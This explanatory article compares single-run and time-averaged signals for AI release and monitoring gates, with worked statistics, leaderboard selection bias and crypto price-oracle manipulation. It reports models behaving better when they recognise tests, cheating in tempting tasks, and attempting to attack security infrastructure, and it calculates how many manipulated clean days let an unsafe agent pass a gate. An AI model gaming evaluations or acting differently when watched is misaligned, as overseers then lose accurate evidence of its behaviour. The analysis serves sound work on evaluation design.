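# Time-averaged rather than instantaneous signals for AI deployment decisions

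## Deployment decisions, readings and averages

AI developers and regulators decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw a system partly by measuring its behavior and comparing the result with a limit. Often the measurement is a snapshot, such as the score from one run of a test suite. A time-averaged signal instead combines many measurements taken over days or months, so one day of unusual or deliberately flattering results affects the decision less. However, the average also responds more slowly to real changes.

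### Three decisions

In August and September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to make three kinds of decision about one model, GPT-6 Astra.

One decision concerned a capability threshold, which is a level of ability or rate of progress at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are necessary. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on August 7 that Astra might be that capable and extended its internal monitoring to all of the model's tool use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by September 1, after further benchmarks and expert-led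 tests, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

After Astra crossed the threshold, OpenAI still had to decide whether to release it. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, judged that these reduced the risk of severe harm enough, and released the model on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) includes evidence from a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. In that simulation, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

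After Astra's release, automatic classifiers check its reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and they stop activity that looks unauthorized. A developer could also track the share of actions the classifiers flag each day and set a slower alarm to go off when that share rises. Averages are useful for this slower alarm, but they would be a poor substitute for the classifiers' fast response to single events.

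A late release keeps a useful system from its users, while a late alarm lets harm continue. If a developer is late to notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the model has the capability before safeguards are in place. Because the consequences of delay differ, there is no reason to expect one rule to suit all three cases. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports general agreement among its experts on a similar point, that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose (more scrutiny, more safeguards, a pause, permission to deploy) and its own metrics.

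### Gates, readings and windows

A gate is a rule that turns evidence about an AI system into a decision to release, continue, restrict or stop. A reading is one measurement of a signal: one evaluation score, say, or one day's rate of unsafe actions. The window is the period whose readings count towards the average, and a time-averaged signal is whatever quantity the gate builds from them, which may be a mean, a median or some running total of evidence. For the plain mean of daily readings $x_t$ over a window of $W$ days, the signal on day $t$ is

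$$m_t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=0}^{W-1} x_{t-i}$$

and the gate compares $m_t$ with a limit $L$.

Many gates in ordinary software work do little or no averaging over time. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), every change to the main code triggers a full test run, and the verdict on that build rests on that run alone. The safety part of the gate requires a pass rate of at least 95%. A result below 66.5% counts as a systemic failure, and marginal shortfalls go to a person for review. Using a single run is reasonable for catching broken code, since every build is new and last week's builds are weak evidence about it. A single run is weaker evidence of how a system will behave over months of use, because the result may reflect chance variation, or somebody, or the model itself, may have gamed the test.

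### More runs or more days

A developer can get more readings by repeating a test many times on one day or by spreading tests over the calendar, and the two methods fix different problems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends both. Repeated runs of identical tasks measure how much an agent's results vary, while later re-evaluation shows whether the agent remains reliable as real conditions move away from those of the test. The gate in *EnterpriseVal* (2026) relies on sample size. If the confidence interval for a metric spans both of its thresholds, the gate returns a request for more samples instead of a verdict.

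More samples on the same day remove the luck of the draw and nothing else. To see this, suppose that each day has its own conditions, which shift the unsafe rate up or down with variance $\sigma_d^2$, and that single runs scatter around that day's rate with variance $\sigma_e^2$. If the days are independent, the mean of $n$ runs on each of $W$ days has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nW}$$

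Raising $n$ shrinks only the second term. If the true rate is 2% and daily conditions typically shift it by one percentage point, 30,000 runs on a single day still give a typical error of 1.0 percentage point. Doing 1,000 runs a day for 30 days instead reduces the error to 0.2 percentage points but delays the result. This calculation assumes that the daily shifts are independent, and a distortion that lasts the whole month does not average out.

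### What varies when the model is fixed

Measurements of a deployed model can vary from day to day even though its weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same until the developer replaces them. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats each interaction as a record of three parts: the prompt with its context, the response, and any feedback that follows from users or tools. The response depends on the prompt, the history before it, the retrieval system that fetches documents for the model, and the rule for choosing among possible next words, all of which can change while the weights stay the same.

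Users change, and some of them are attackers who learn. In a June 2026 article, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, and argues on that basis against "one and done" security. If there is always another such prompt to find, an unchanged model's unsafe rate can rise because people have found one and shared it.

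System instructions, the text that a developer or business places before the user's words, can change overnight. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, still has safeguard plans from October 2024 on its policy page. They include adjusting a model's prompting to reinforce safety constraints when the company cannot patch a new jailbreak at once. Elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out what a model can do, can also vary. Anthropic acknowledged on the same page that some of its past evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

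Averaging test scores is a poor way to measure what a model can do, because scores depend on how well the testers elicit its abilities. If January's testers were careless and March's were thorough, the mean of their scores understates the model's ability, and the best score is closer to the truth. Averages do suit questions about how often a system does something or how fast a field is moving.

Model versions also change, often under the same product name, and each new version has different weights. OpenAI built tests that tempt models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned task. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests and that Astra never did. If a developer switched between two such models halfway through a 30-day window, the mean would be 28%, which describes neither model. Restarting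 the window with each new version is a sensible fix, but it limits the average to the time between releases, so a developer that releases every two weeks would never fill a 30-day window.

Before release a system has no ordinary users, so most of the variation over time has to come from fresh test questions, new red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) and different tools. A limited release can supply some of the rest, as when OpenAI opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers first.

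### A worked example

Suppose a company lets an AI agent act on customers' accounts and sets a limit of 2% unsafe actions. For simplicity, assume each day's reading is exact. The company can use a gate based on one day's reading or on the mean of 30 daily readings.

Consider an agent whose true rate is 3%, so that it ought to fail. It passes the one-day gate by being clean, with no unsafe actions at all, on the day of the reading. To pass the 30-day gate it has to be clean for more than 10 days, because with exactly 10 clean days the mean is 3% × 20/30, or 2%, which is still at the limit. In general, if the true rate is $p$ and the manipulation lowers it to $q$ on the days it lasts, the number of manipulated days $k$ must satisfy

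$$k > W\,\frac{p-L}{p-q}$$

A half-hearted manipulation, one that lowers the rate from 3% to 1%, needs more than 15 days.

Now consider an honest agent that gets worse. Its rate has been 1% for months and jumps to 5% one morning, perhaps because of a new tool. After $d$ days the window holds $d$ bad days and $30-d$ good ones, and the mean reaches 2% after 7.5 days. For a jump from $a$ to $b$, the detection delay, the time between the real change and the alarm, is

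$$d = W\,\frac{L-a}{b-a}$$

At 10,000 actions a day, the agent takes 3,750 unsafe actions before the mean reaches the limit, 3,000 more than at its old rate. A one-day gate would have detected the change with its first full reading.

Both formulas are proportional to $W$. That is the whole trade-off for a plain mean. In whole days, it looks like this:

| Window | Clean days a 3% agent needs to pass | Day on which the mean first exceeds 2% after a jump from 1% to 5% |
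|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 1 |
| 7 days | 3 | 2 |
| 30 days | 11 | 8 |
| 90 days | 31 | 23 |

The distance from the limit matters as much as the length of the window. An agent at 2.1% needs only two clean days in 30 to pass, whereas one at 10% needs 25. Similarly, a jump from 1% to 50% pushes the average over the limit within the first day, but a jump from 1% to 2.5% takes 20 days to do so. A long average is therefore slowest to reflect modest deteriorations, which also do the least damage per day.

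A rival or prankster might also try to force a shutdown by flooding the agent with hostile prompts for a day. If the unsafe-action rate is normally 1%, that day's rate has to exceed 31% before the 30-day mean passes the 2% threshold. This helps when the spike is a prank, but a real disaster in which a quarter of the day's actions are unsafe would raise the mean only to 1.8% and would not trigger the gate.

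This arithmetic leaves out how much effort each clean day takes the manipulator. For some manipulators it may be almost none, in which case 11 clean days would not be much harder to fake than one. The arithmetic also leaves out alarms that work better than a plain moving average. CUSUM, a rule that adds up evidence of a change and restarts from zero when the evidence points the other way, can often detect a lasting change sooner at the same rate of false alarms.

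### The same idea under other names

No single work appears to present time-averaging as a general defense for AI deployment decisions, so it is better seen as a design principle that draws on several fields. Statistics contributes tests and alarm rules for evidence that arrives gradually. Market designers have long used average prices, which are harder to manipulate than the last trade. Software operators are used to alarms that go off only after a second or third bad reading. In *Harbormaster* (2026), a system for spotting unusual ship movements, one alarm requires three consecutive one-minute periods at or above its threshold.

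Parts of the principle have nonetheless appeared in AI, mostly in proposals about how much freedom to give an agent. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) comes closest. For each skill, it measures the share of an agent's outputs that needed human correction over windows of consecutive outputs. Promotion checks use windows that do not overlap. The agent automatically loses autonomy when its correction rate passes a limit, and using a rate is meant to keep ordinary noise from repeatedly changing its status. But the windows are measured in outputs rather than days, so anyone who can run a few hundred easy tasks through the agent in an hour can fill one in that time. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers agents that repair network faults, comes closer to using calendar time because it requires performance to stay above the thresholds for a minimum period.

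Several of these designs deliberately loosen control more slowly than they tighten it. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), an agent earns authority over a number of review cycles and loses it after one verified incident. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise allows for minimum observation periods before promotion and a quicker demotion. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) imposes a waiting time on permissive policy changes but not on restrictive ones. This asymmetry is arguably right, since in the worked example a long window helps when a bad system is seeking permission and hurts when a good system has turned bad.

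Xie gives the most general definition of an alarm, as the first moment when a statistic computed from all the scores so far exceeds a limit chosen to control false alarms. The 30-day mean is one of many such statistics. Xie's article is a position piece without experiments. Xie is mainly concerned with drift, but also lists adversarial use among the things that change.

Capability thresholds already have explicit time windows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compares the pace of AI progress with the fastest earlier pace that lasted at least three model generations. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose an industry-wide minimum, which a model would cross by making AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They took the duration from OpenAI's wording, which requires the faster pace to hold "sustainably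 for several months", and read "several" as three.

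## Why a single evaluation result misleads

A single test result can be wrong because of luck in that run, because somebody picked it from many results, because the developer tuned the model to the test, or because the model recognized the test and behaved differently. Averaging more results reduces the effect of luck, and also the effect of picking if every result is included. It does little about tuning and recognition, which can push every result in the same direction.

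### Random variation between runs

The agent from the earlier example acts unsafely 3% of the time, above the limit of 2%. If the company estimates this rate from 500 randomly chosen tasks, the agent will act unsafely on 15 of them on average. It passes if it acts unsafely on nine or fewer, which happens by chance about 7% of the time. With 5,000 tasks, the probability of passing falls below 1 in 10,000.

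A high score on single tries can also hide how unreliable a system is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 86% on a stricter score that requires consistent success across repeated tries and variants.

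Chance alone would produce most of that drop, since four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, all succeed only 89% of the time. If a model had failed the same 3% of families every time, its strict score would have stayed near 97%. Averaging can measure scattered failures like these well, as long as the average covers different wordings as well as repeated runs. The failure rates describe deliberately awkward questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

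Some evaluation results are too imprecise to settle a decision. METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% success. METR (2026) estimates a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, it estimates at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a policy required stronger safeguards at 24 hours, the Mythos Preview result would be compatible with either requiring them or not. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

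Running the same tasks again would hardly help, because each model already attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The bigger problem is the shortage of long tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) reports that this made the intervals for recent models significantly tighter. But the models kept improving, and by November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

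### Picking the best of many

Suppose that a developer makes ten equally good attempts at a test, and that the scores scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the ten is right on average, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. The highest of the ten is on average 1.54 too high. Choosing the highest has turned random error into a consistent bias, and further attempts make it worse:

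| Attempts | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.32 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.10 |

Testing several versions can greatly raise the chance that an unsafe agent passes a deployment gate. If a developer tries ten versions of the 3% agent, all equally unsafe, on 500 tasks each, there is a 50% chance that at least one passes. A team with no intent to cheat gets the same odds over ten tries if it changes a setting, reruns the test and stops at the first pass. Checking the data repeatedly while a single test is still running causes a similar problem, which sequential tests address.

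Versions usually do differ in quality, and then the best score reflects both quality and luck. If the real differences have variance $\sigma_t^2$ and the measurement error has variance $\sigma_e^2$, both with bell-shaped distributions, luck on average makes up this share of the winner's lead over the typical version:

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

When noise and real differences between versions contribute equally to the variance in test scores, half of the top version's lead will, on average, disappear on a retest. A developer can therefore reasonably use test scores to choose its best version, provided it then tests the winner on fresh questions and bases the release decision on the second result.

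In evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the bias is toward caution. A lucky high score triggers safeguards too early, which usually does less harm than triggering them too late.

### Selection on a public leaderboard

A public leaderboard may never show a developer's unsuccessful attempts. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2 million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some developers were testing many unreleased variants and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

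To see how much scores vary by chance, the team entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer free to publish either score would have published 1069 and ranked higher because of that noise.

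The two sides also disagree about how much a developer can gain this way. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as more votes arrive.

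A rough calculation suggests a bias between these figures. The margin of about 21 points on each Aya score implies a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would start out about 21 points too high, which is far less than 100 but enough to pass several rivals. New votes gradually dilute the bias. If a score combines 2,000 votes from the selection stage with 2,000 later ones, half of the bias remains. A score computed only from the later votes has no such bias.

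Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, it planned to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, every score that includes votes from before a model's release is preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Developers may still test many variants privately, and Arena still gives those results only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every result permanently and limiting private variants, for example to three at a time.

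Outsiders cannot simply correct a published score for selection, because they do not know how many variants a developer tried or how similar those variants were. Similarity matters because near-identical variants get nearly the same score on the same questions, so picking the best one inflates the score only slightly. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden tries a published lead could withstand at each level of similarity. In its examples, 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

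In 391 of 394 cases checked on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a model's lead over the one ranked directly below it was too small to be statistically convincing, even before any correction for hidden selection. Ordinary noise already makes the order of most neighboring models uncertain, so hidden selection is a secondary problem for them. It matters more for the few leads that look solid.

Yang and Chen's method assumes that the developer chooses from a fixed set of variants, so it does not cover a developer that studies its scores and builds new variants in response.

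### Errors that every reading shares

The limits of averaging are easiest to see if each reading $x_i$ is split into three parts:

$$x_i = \theta + b + e_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the true value, $e_i$ is an error peculiar to one reading, and $b$ is an error that all readings share. If the $e_i$ are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $n$ readings has a typical error (root mean square) of

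$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Suppose each reading has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 2$ points, and all readings share a bias of $b = 1$ point. A single reading is then typically off by 2.2 points, the mean of ten by 1.2, and the mean of a hundred by 1.02. More readings can't bring the typical error below 1 point, because averaging doesn't remove the shared bias. So whether a time-averaged gate is worth its delay depends on how much of the error varies between readings.

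METR's time horizons may share an error, because they all depend on estimates of how long the tasks take people. METR (2026) thinks that correcting for noise in those estimates might lower the horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, but cannot rule out anything from 0% to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that uncertainty about the human times widens the confidence intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

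The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If all horizons are too long by the same factor, that factor cancels in comparisons between them. A shared error can therefore invalidate a threshold set at a particular level of ability while having little effect on one based on the rate of progress.

Tuning a model to a known test also produces an error that every run of the test shares. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different proportions of Arena data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. As the proportion rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show that ratings from human voters would rise as much.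 It does show that training on similar material can inflate a test score, and repeating the test would not remove that inflation.

Keeping questions private is an obvious defense against tuning. A large gap between public and private results suggests tuning but doesn't prove it. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, while most models' horizons barely change. METR traces the drop to high scores on one group of tasks, RE-Bench, and thinks those scores are probably legitimate. The model may be unusually good at that kind of work.

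### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. It can cause the same error across evaluations even if nobody outside the model is trying to game them.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affects the behavior of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026. It reported the results in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses this system card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript of an automated behavioral audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%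 for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can use the 43% to correct the model's safety scores. If awareness makes models behave better, its rise would also make newer models look safer relative to older ones, so comparing models would not cancel out the error.

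A small experiment suggests that a model's behavior can change substantially when it believes it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task built to tempt them into cheating, then repeated it with a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Because the prompt told the models about the test, the result doesn't show how often they would notice one unaided. Fable 5.2 may notice some tests unaided, since it almost never cheated in most of peralice's other traps but did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws.

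Suppose a model acts unsafely 3% of the time in ordinary use but only 0.5% of the time when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 60% of the tests, the expected result is 1.5%, which is under the gate's 2% limit. After 10,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.3% to 1.7%, so the extra runs only make the company more confident in the wrong number. By the earlier formula for manipulated days, with recognized tests in place of days, the model's expected result falls below the limit once it recognizes more than 40% of the tests. If it recognizes every test, repeating the tests provides no further information about its ordinary behavior.

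More varied tests can help if the model recognizes some test designs less often than others, because the results will differ and expose the problem. A developer is also likely to learn more from running the same task with and without a cue, as peralice did, than from another hundred identical runs.

### Readings from ordinary use

Measurements from ordinary use avoid part of the problem because the model has no artificial test to recognize. In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment test results. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, and it was more confident in this because the model had already spent weeks in public use without major incidents.

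Evidence from deployment is strongest for problems that are common and noticeable, and weak for rare disasters. If no serious incident occurs in $n$ independent interactions, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is about $3/n$. A developer would therefore need about 300,000 clean interactions to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, and each one exposes a real person to the system. A limited release reduces that exposure but also collects evidence more slowly. A clean record is also weak evidence of how a system will behave after a decision is final if the system behaves well only until then.

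Actions in ordinary use are also not labeled as safe or unsafe. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If 1% of actions are unsafe, it flags 1.9% of all actions, and more than half of those flags are false. If the false-flag rate then doubles because users have moved on to new topics, the flagged share rises to 2.9% even though the agent is behaving no worse. Averaging over a month would not remove this error. Human reviewers can correct it by labeling a random sample, but at two minutes per action, labeling 500 a day takes about 17 hours of work each day.

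Those reviewers also have to read what people wrote to the system, which users may not expect. Arena shares conversations from its tests of unreleased models with the models' developers, after using automated tools to remove personal and sensitive data. These tools can miss details that identify someone, such as a rare illness or a description of a workplace. Sharing can also make later evaluations less reliable, because developers can train their next models on the conversations and so tune them to the kind of prompts used to test them.

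## How averaging raises the cost of manipulation

Averaging deters a manipulator only if distorting many readings costs more than distorting one. Engineers have worked out that cost in dollars for cryptocurrency exchanges. Lending programs there rely on average prices, so anyone who can distort the average can profit from a bad loan.

### How a trader can push a price

An automated exchange holds a pool of two assets and sets the price from the amount of each. Suppose a pool contains 1 million tokens and $1 million. In the simplest design, the price is the number of dollars divided by the number of tokens, here $1, and every trade must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged. A buyer who pays $414,000 receives 293,000 tokens, and the price doubles to $2. A lending program that uses the price at that moment overvalues the token, so the buyer can offer tokens as security, borrow more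 than the tokens are worth and never repay.

Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets, make this expensive. When they see the token at $2 here and $1 elsewhere, they sell tokens to the pool until the price returns to $1, and they collect the buyer's $414,000 in the process. The buyer still has 293,000 tokens, but at $1 each, and has lost about $121,000. In general, if the pool holds $Y$ dollars and the attacker pushes the price to $r$ times its true value, the loss is

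$$Y\left(\sqrt{r}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}-2\right)$$

This ignores trading fees and assumes that arbitrageurs restore the price completely.

### Averaging from a running total

Uniswap's *Oracles*, the documentation of one such exchange, describes how its second version produces a time-weighted average price. The exchange runs on the Ethereum blockchain, which processes transactions in batches called blocks, now one every 12 seconds. At the start of each block, before any new trade, the software notes the price, multiplies it by the number of seconds it has lasted and adds the result to a running total $C$. The average between times $t_1$ and $t_2$ is then

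$$\text{average price} = \frac{C(t_2)-C(t_1)}{t_2-t_1}$$

If the price is $10 for 50 minutes and $13 for the next 10, the total rises by 30,000 + 7,800 = 37,800. Dividing by 3,600 seconds gives an average of $10.50. This calculation needs only the total at the start and end of the hour, however many trades took place in between.

A false price that someone creates and reverses within one block lasts no time, so it has no effect on the average. A thousand quick trades at a false price also count no more than a single trade if the price lasts equally long. AI developers could likewise publish a running total of daily unsafe-action rates, so that outsiders could compute the average over any period, not just the one the developer preferred.

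Uniswap estimates that the cost of manipulating the average grows roughly in proportion to both the money in the pool and the length of the window. It reasons that a manipulator who wants to raise a one-hour average by 5% must raise the price by 5% in every block for an hour, losing money to arbitrageurs each time. By the formula above, this costs about $595 per block in the million-dollar pool, or about $179,000 for the 300 blocks in an hour.

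### One extreme reading

That estimate assumes that the attacker holds the price up for the whole window. *TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) showed that a single extreme reading can move an arithmetic mean more cheaply. ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022) gives an example. Suppose the true price is 1 and the attacker wants the mean of 100 readings to be 2. The attacker can get that mean by holding the price at 2 for all 100 readings, or by pushing it to 101 for one reading and leaving the other 99 at 1.

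In the million-dollar pool, the single spike costs $8.1 million and the sustained attack $12.1 million. The spike is cheaper because the cost of a large push grows only with the square root of the price. Pushing the price to 101 times its starting value costs about 67 times as much as doubling it, but shifts the mean by the same amount as doubling 100 readings.

The advantage depends on the target, though. The same formula gives these costs:

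| Attacker's aim | Same push in every reading | One extreme reading |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a 300-reading mean by 5% | $0.18 million | $2.25 million |
| Double a 100-reading mean | $12.1 million | $8.1 million |
| Double a 400-reading mean | $48.5 million | $18.1 million |

Uniswap's estimate therefore works for small distortions, where sustained manipulation costs less than a spike. For large distortions, it overstates how much a long window protects, because quadrupling the window only about doubles the cost of a spike. ChainSecurity likewise says a spike is cheaper only when the window is long enough.

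Both costs depend on the arbitrageurs. In 2022 Ethereum changed how it chooses who assembles each block, and participants now learn up to 12.8 minutes ahead when their turn will come. A participant with two turns in a row can distort the price in one block and restore it in the next before anyone else can trade, losing little besides fees. ChainSecurity calculated that someone with 0.15% of the stake that determines these turns, worth about $35 million at the time, would get two in a row every 62 days on average. The attack would still tie up a lot of capital, but averaging would no longer make it expensive.

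### Means, medians and caps

One response is to use an average that gives extreme readings less influence, such as the geometric mean, which Uniswap's third version uses. The geometric mean of $n$ readings is the $n$th root of their product. In *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake*, Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister (2022) calculated what it would take to raise a 30-minute average of 150 readings by 20%. A single reading at 31 times the true price is enough to do this to an arithmetic mean, but for a geometric mean the reading has to be more than 700 billion times the true price. Producing that reading in the large pool they examined would have cost about $710 billion.

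With two false readings, the sum fell to $978 million. The geometric mean makes a single false reading almost useless, but each further one makes the attack much easier. An attacker must control three consecutive blocks to produce two false readings in a row. Adams and colleagues, who work for the company behind Uniswap, expected a participant with 1% of the stake to control three consecutive blocks about once every five months, and one with 10% to do so 181 times a month.

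In a quiet market, false readings don't move the median, the middle value when the readings are in order, until they fill about half of the window. *Median prices as alternative to TWAP*, by the developer hoytech, describes a price record that uses the median. If its window holds 144 readings, an attacker can distort 71 of them without moving the median, but after the 72nd it jumps to the false price. One reader objected that this makes sustained attacks cheaper, because the attacker has to pay for only half of the window. The median also doesn't move at first after a genuine price change, but it reaches the new price halfway through the window, when a mean has covered only half of the distance. hoytech was unsure whether the median or the geometric mean was better overall and had the software report both.

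Another option, suggested by Adams and colleagues, is to limit how far the recorded price can move from one reading to the next. With a limit of about 2.5 times, an attacker would have to control at least 30 of the 150 readings to raise the geometric mean by 20%. They estimate that a participant with 30% of the stake would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting that many. The limit would also mean that a real collapse or surge takes several readings to register in full.

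To compare the four, suppose there are 30 readings and the true value is always 1. In the last row, the cap replaces any reading above 2 with 2 and any reading below 0.5 with 0.5.

| Average | One reading of 100 | Ten readings of 100 | Sixteen readings of 100 | One reading of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.3 | 34 | 54 | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean | 1.2 | 4.6 | 12 | 0 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
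| Capped arithmetic mean | 1.03 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.98 |

A fixed cap like this one resists all of these attacks, but it would also permanently hide a real hundredfold rise. A limit on how much each reading can differ from the last eventually lets a lasting change through.

### Averaging safety scores

Most AI safety readings are rates or scores between 0 and 1, so the extreme spikes that trouble exchanges cannot occur. If someone replaces one reading $x_j$ out of 30 with a false value $x_j'$, the mean changes by

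$$\frac{|x_j'-x_j|}{30}\le\frac{1}{30}$$

because two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. A manipulator who controls $k$ readings can move the mean by at most $k/30$.

A shift of 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points, is still more than enough to cross a 2% limit on unsafe actions, but a shift that large can only be upward, when someone provokes a burst of failures. A manipulator who wants an unsafe agent to pass can move the mean much less, because a rate cannot fall below zero. If the true rate is 3%, each day without unsafe actions lowers the 30-day mean by only 0.1 percentage points.

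The geometric mean is a bad choice for unsafe-action rates. A single day with no unsafe actions makes the product zero, so an agent that misbehaves on the other 29 days of a 30-day window still gets a perfect score. The geometric mean suits quantities that grow by multiplication and never reach zero, such as the length of task a model can complete.

Using the median instead of the mean gives mixed results. In the earlier worked example, where the limit is 2% and the window is 30 days, the median raises the number of clean days that a 3% agent needs from 11 to 15. But it lowers the number for a 10% agent from 25 to 16, so it is most lenient toward the worst systems. The median also responds slowly. If a good agent's rate jumps from 1% to 50%, the mean exceeds the limit on the first day and the median on the fifteenth. Because the median is designed to ignore extreme days, a developer that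 cares about bad days should not use it.

If each day's rate were capped at 5%, a prankster would need eight days of hostile prompts, rather than one, to shut down a normally safe agent. But the cap would reduce the effect of a real one-day disaster just as much, and it doesn't protect against falsely good readings. For a release decision, where the main worry is an unsafe system that looks safe, the plain mean of bounded readings resists manipulation fairly well.

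### MetaDAO's decision markets

MetaDAO, an organization on the Solana blockchain, uses averaged prices to make yes-or-no decisions. It follows futarchy, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000. Under futarchy, an organization uses market prices to predict the effect of a decision and chooses the option with the better forecast. Anyone may propose an action to MetaDAO, such as paying a developer for new software. Traders then bet on what MetaDAO's token, META, will be worth if the proposal passes and if it fails.

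Each proposal has a pass market and a fail market. A trader who deposits one META receives one pass token and one fail token and can trade each in its own market. If the proposal passes, holders can exchange pass tokens for META and the fail tokens become worthless. If it fails, the reverse happens. Deposited dollars split the same way, so trades in the losing market have no lasting effect.

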